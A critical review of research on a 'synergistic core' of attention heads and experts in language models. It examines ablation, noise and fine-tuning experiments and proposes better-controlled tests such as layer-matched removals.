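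The Pythia result shows that not every transformer produces the arch automatically. It doesn't show that the arch reflects the integration of information, since training changes many things at once. For example, early heads might learn to respond to the same features of the current token, which would make their outputs rise and fall together and raise their redundancy.

### Removing components in synergy order

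In the removal test, Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues removed attention heads in three models and experts in DeepSeek-V2-Lite. They removed them cumulatively, starting with the most synergistic, and measured the mean KL divergence from the intact model on its own responses. They compared this with removal in five random orders. Removal in synergy order changed the predictions more in all four models. The paper plots the difference but gives no table of values.

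Chance is unlikely to explain the result. If the synergy order did more damage than all five random orders in each of four unrelated models, the probability of this happening by chance would be 1 in 6⁴, or 1 in 1,296. The experiments appear to use the same prompts for ranking and testing, but this matters less than usual because the ranking does not use the damage that removal causes.

A more serious problem is that the ranking varies with depth. The paper says that its controls have the same number of parameters, but it doesn't mention drawing them from the same layers. Removing the top-ranked components concentrates the damage in the middle of the model, while removing components in random order spreads it over all layers. Matching by layer can change the result completely, as it did for the repetition and novelty heads in Llama-3.1-70B.

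Depth could also have worked against the finding. Random sets include heads from the first layers, where damage is often severe, and several pruning studies have found that middle layers are the easiest to remove. Ablating heads in synergy order still did more harm than ablating them at random. So I would not assume that a layer-matched control would erase the effect, but nobody can tell how much of it would remain.

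The best test would compare heads within layers. An experimenter would remove the most synergistic quarter of the heads in every layer, then, in a separate run, the least synergistic quarter. Both removals take the same number of heads from each layer, so depth can't explain a difference between them. Repeating the removal with 99 random sets, each with a quarter of the heads in every layer, would allow a p-value as low as 0.01. The experimenter should first check that the heads in each layer rank in roughly the same order of synergy on two halves of the prompts. If they don't, the experimenter could conclude little from a negative result.

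The paper also doesn't specify what replaced the components' outputs. It describes the components as "deactivated", which suggests that the researchers set the outputs to zero. If they did, ablating the synergistic heads might have had a larger effect simply because those heads have larger constant outputs. Repeating the curves with mean and resample ablation, with the means taken from other prompts of the same kind, would show whether this is the reason.

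For experts, the paper also doesn't say whether the router picks a replacement for a removed expert or how it weights the remaining ones. DeepSeek-V2-Lite has two super experts, and removing them alone does severe damage. A random quarter of the routed experts contains at least one of them 44% of the time, so the height of a curve could depend largely on when these two are removed. An experimenter could report where the two fall in each removal order, then repeat the test with both left in place. A clear result in the repeated test would be notable, because Engmann and colleagues found that routing statistics, including output size, hardly predicted the damage from removing single experts in the same model.

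The test also lacks a redundant-first order, which would need only one more curve per model because the ranking already exists. It could reveal heads that score low but matter a lot. Similarly, in their study of sycophancy, Jain and colleagues found an influential head that did not stand out in their attention measures, and they discovered its influence only by ablating it.

Finally, Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues treat KL divergence as a proxy for performance when they present this result. Elsewhere they call it a proxy for "behavioural impact", which is more accurate. Most of the 60 prompts have no single right answer, but the ten arithmetic questions do. Scoring the model's freely written answers to a few hundred such questions, along the same removal curves, would show how the divergence relates to errors.

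### Adding noise and testing mathematics

The noise test does measure performance. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the most synergistic quarter of the components, the most redundant quarter or a random subset, and measured accuracy on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. Accuracy fell most with noise in the synergistic quarter and least with noise in the redundant quarter. For heads, they added the noise to the query rows and output columns, which belong to one head each, so this avoids the problem of shared keys and values.

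The paper doesn't report how strong the noise was or whether it was scaled to the weights, so the same noise may have disturbed some heads more than others.

There is a second source of inequality. If the noise in a head's output columns forms a matrix $E$ with standard deviation $\sigma$, the head adds an extra vector $E\,r$ to the residual stream, where $r$ is its normal output. With $d$ entries in the stream,

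$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert E\,r\rVert^2=d\,\sigma^2\,\lVert r\rVert^2$$

A head whose output has length 6 therefore adds three times as much noise as one whose output has length 2. If synergistic heads tend to have larger outputs, their noise does more harm for that reason alone.

The experimenter could fix both problems by adjusting the noise until each set of heads disturbs the residual stream equally on ordinary text before comparing accuracy. The comparison should cover several draws of noise and several noise levels. Drawing the sets within layers, as in the removal test, would also control for depth.

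A mathematics benchmark also can't show by itself that the core supports "higher-order" computation, because damage that garbles all of a model's writing would lower the score too. Measuring the share of readable answers would help detect such damage, as would testing the model on a simple task with answers of similar length, such as copying out a worked solution.

If the core integrates information, removing it should do the most extra damage on complex prompts. The existing data can test this because the six prompt categories run from simple to complex. Open-ended writing has more uncertain tokens than grammar correction, which by itself affects KL divergence, so the fair comparison is between synergy-ordered and random removal within each category.

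### Unimportant or interchangeable?

Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues expected noise in redundant components to do little harm, because redundancy provides robustness. On this view, the redundant heads do useful work, but others can take over when one fails. Noise would also do little harm if those heads did very little.

The test's design makes the takeover explanation harder to defend. The experiment added noise to the whole redundant quarter of heads at once. If these heads were substitutes for each other, this should have done more damage than adding noise to a random set, but it did less. Either the redundant heads matter little for mathematics, or their substitutes lie outside the quarter, or the noise was too weak to disable them.

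A direct test of this would be to remove pairs of heads and compare the joint damage with the sum of the damage from removing each head alone. The theory predicts that the joint damage will be more than the sum for highly redundant pairs, because the heads can replace each other, and less than the sum for highly synergistic pairs, because the task depends on both heads together.

An experimenter could ablate the 100 most redundant pairs, the 100 most synergistic pairs and 100 other pairs from the same layers, removing the members of each pair separately and then together. The experimenter should measure the change in the logit difference between a right and a wrong answer, because Jain and colleagues' joint KL measurements showed how easily KL divergence suggests interactions that don't exist. If removing both members of the redundant pairs had no more effect than the sum of their separate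 effects, "redundant" would describe how their outputs vary over time and not their function.

Riedl and Rosas make the same distinction in general terms, warning that synergy in observed activity is not the same as synergy under intervention, and that interaction in a system's behaviour doesn't prove interaction in its mechanism. But they still count the ablations as evidence that the core is "causally necessary" for capabilities that require integration. That claim is stronger than the two tests support while the questions of depth and noise remain open.

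### The reply to studies that remove middle layers

Other researchers can often delete middle layers with little loss of performance, which is odd if those layers contain the core. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues cite several such studies, including ShortGPT, and reply that the benchmarks in those studies may not have required much integration of information. Middle layers would then be essential for hard tasks even though they look dispensable on simple ones.

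Some evidence fits this reply. For example, He et al. found that removing attention modules can hurt written answers while sparing multiple-choice scores. But written answers differ from multiple choice in other ways besides how much integration they require. The removal test also fits the reply rather poorly. Many of its prompts are as simple as correcting "He go to school every day", yet removal in synergy order still did more damage than random removal over the whole set.

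A cleaner test would keep the format fixed and vary only the need to combine facts. "Is Oslo in Norway?" takes one fact, while "Is Oslo further north than Rome?" takes two, and both need a one-word answer. The reply would have direct support if damaging the core lowered accuracy more on two-fact questions than on one-fact questions, and if this gap were larger than the one caused by damaging other heads from the same layers. The intact model would need to score about equally well on both kinds of question, so that accuracy could fall about equally far on each.

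### Training the core instead of damaging it

Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues also tried to improve a model through its core. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B while updating only the most synergistic half of its heads, the most redundant half or a random half. Some runs used supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce given solutions, and others used reinforcement learning, in which it writes its own solutions and receives rewards for good ones. They ran each kind of training five times per group of heads, and the reinforcement learning runs lasted 5,000 steps.

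The three groups did not differ significantly on MATH under supervised fine-tuning. Under reinforcement learning, training the synergistic half gave the best results, beating the redundant half by about 5.0 standard deviations and the random half by about 1.4, after a correction for the small number of runs.

The advantage over the redundant half is too large to attribute to chance. The advantage over the random half is less certain. With five runs per group, a difference of 1.4 standard deviations gives a p-value of about 0.04, and a strict correction for three comparisons would require 0.017. The researchers also reported the best of six checkpoints from each run, chosen by its score on the same benchmark. This raises all the scores, especially in groups whose scores vary a lot between checkpoints. Choosing checkpoints on separate problems would avoid this bias.

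This evidence is useful because it doesn't depend on a replacement value or a noise scale. However, heads that respond well to training may not be the ones the model already relies on. The depth problem also remains, since middle layers might be a better place to train regardless of their synergy. Training the more synergistic half of the heads in every layer, and comparing that with training the less synergistic half, would separate the effect of synergy from that of depth.

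Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues attribute the null result to supervised fine-tuning encouraging memorisation, which could happen anywhere in a model. They may be right, but they didn't measure memorisation, and five runs per group could miss a modest difference. Testing both sets of trained models on problems unlike the training data would be a first check on this explanation.

They list fine-tuning instead of full training from scratch as a limitation. They also note that they left out ordinary feed-forward blocks, which hold a large share of a model's parameters, and that their own prompts are no substitute for standard benchmarks.

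### Three removal orders on school maths

Zhang and colleagues fill some of these gaps. Their study builds on the synergistic core paper and uses the same decomposition, but calls persistent synergy "composition" and persistent redundancy "preservation". It therefore tests the same idea with different choices, rather than confirming it by an independent method.

| | Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
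|---|---|---|
| Text for the ranking | 60 varied prompts, 100 tokens each | 10 GSM8K questions, up to 2,048 tokens each |
| Score | synergy rank minus redundancy rank | synergy minus redundancy |
| Intervention | removal, or Gaussian noise | zeroing query and output weights |
| Orders of removal | synergistic first, random | synergistic first, redundant first, random |
| Measure during removal | KL divergence | GSM8K accuracy |

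Zhang and colleagues say what they replace each head with, add the missing redundant-first order and count correct answers at every step. They leave the first and last layers out of all three orders, so the results don't depend on when heads in an especially fragile first layer are removed. In all five models, removing synergistic heads first lowered accuracy more than removing redundant heads first. It also "typically" lowered accuracy more than removing heads at random, so there may be exceptions.

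Together with the noise test, this makes it fairly likely that the ranking picks out heads that matter for solving mathematics problems. It doesn't show why they matter, because Zhang and colleagues don't match their random heads by layer either. They used several seeds for the random order only "when available", so some of the random curves may come from a single order.

Their results also do not all place the core in the middle layers. The synergistic region begins early in Qwen3-4B and is broad and uneven in Gemma3-12B. When they scored only the feed-forward blocks of Qwen3-8B, synergy rose gradually towards the later layers instead of peaking in the middle. The location of the core therefore depends partly on which components a researcher measures, so the original study's omission of feed-forward blocks matters more.

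Llama-3.1-8B is the most useful of the tested models for checking whether depth explains the difference in accuracy, because its synergistic and redundant heads alternate through the intermediate layers instead of forming separate bands. An experimenter could pair each highly synergistic head with a highly redundant one from the same layer or the next, then compare accuracy with only the synergistic heads in these pairs removed to accuracy with only the redundant ones removed. If accuracy still fell much further without the synergistic heads, depth would no longer be a plausible explanation in that model.
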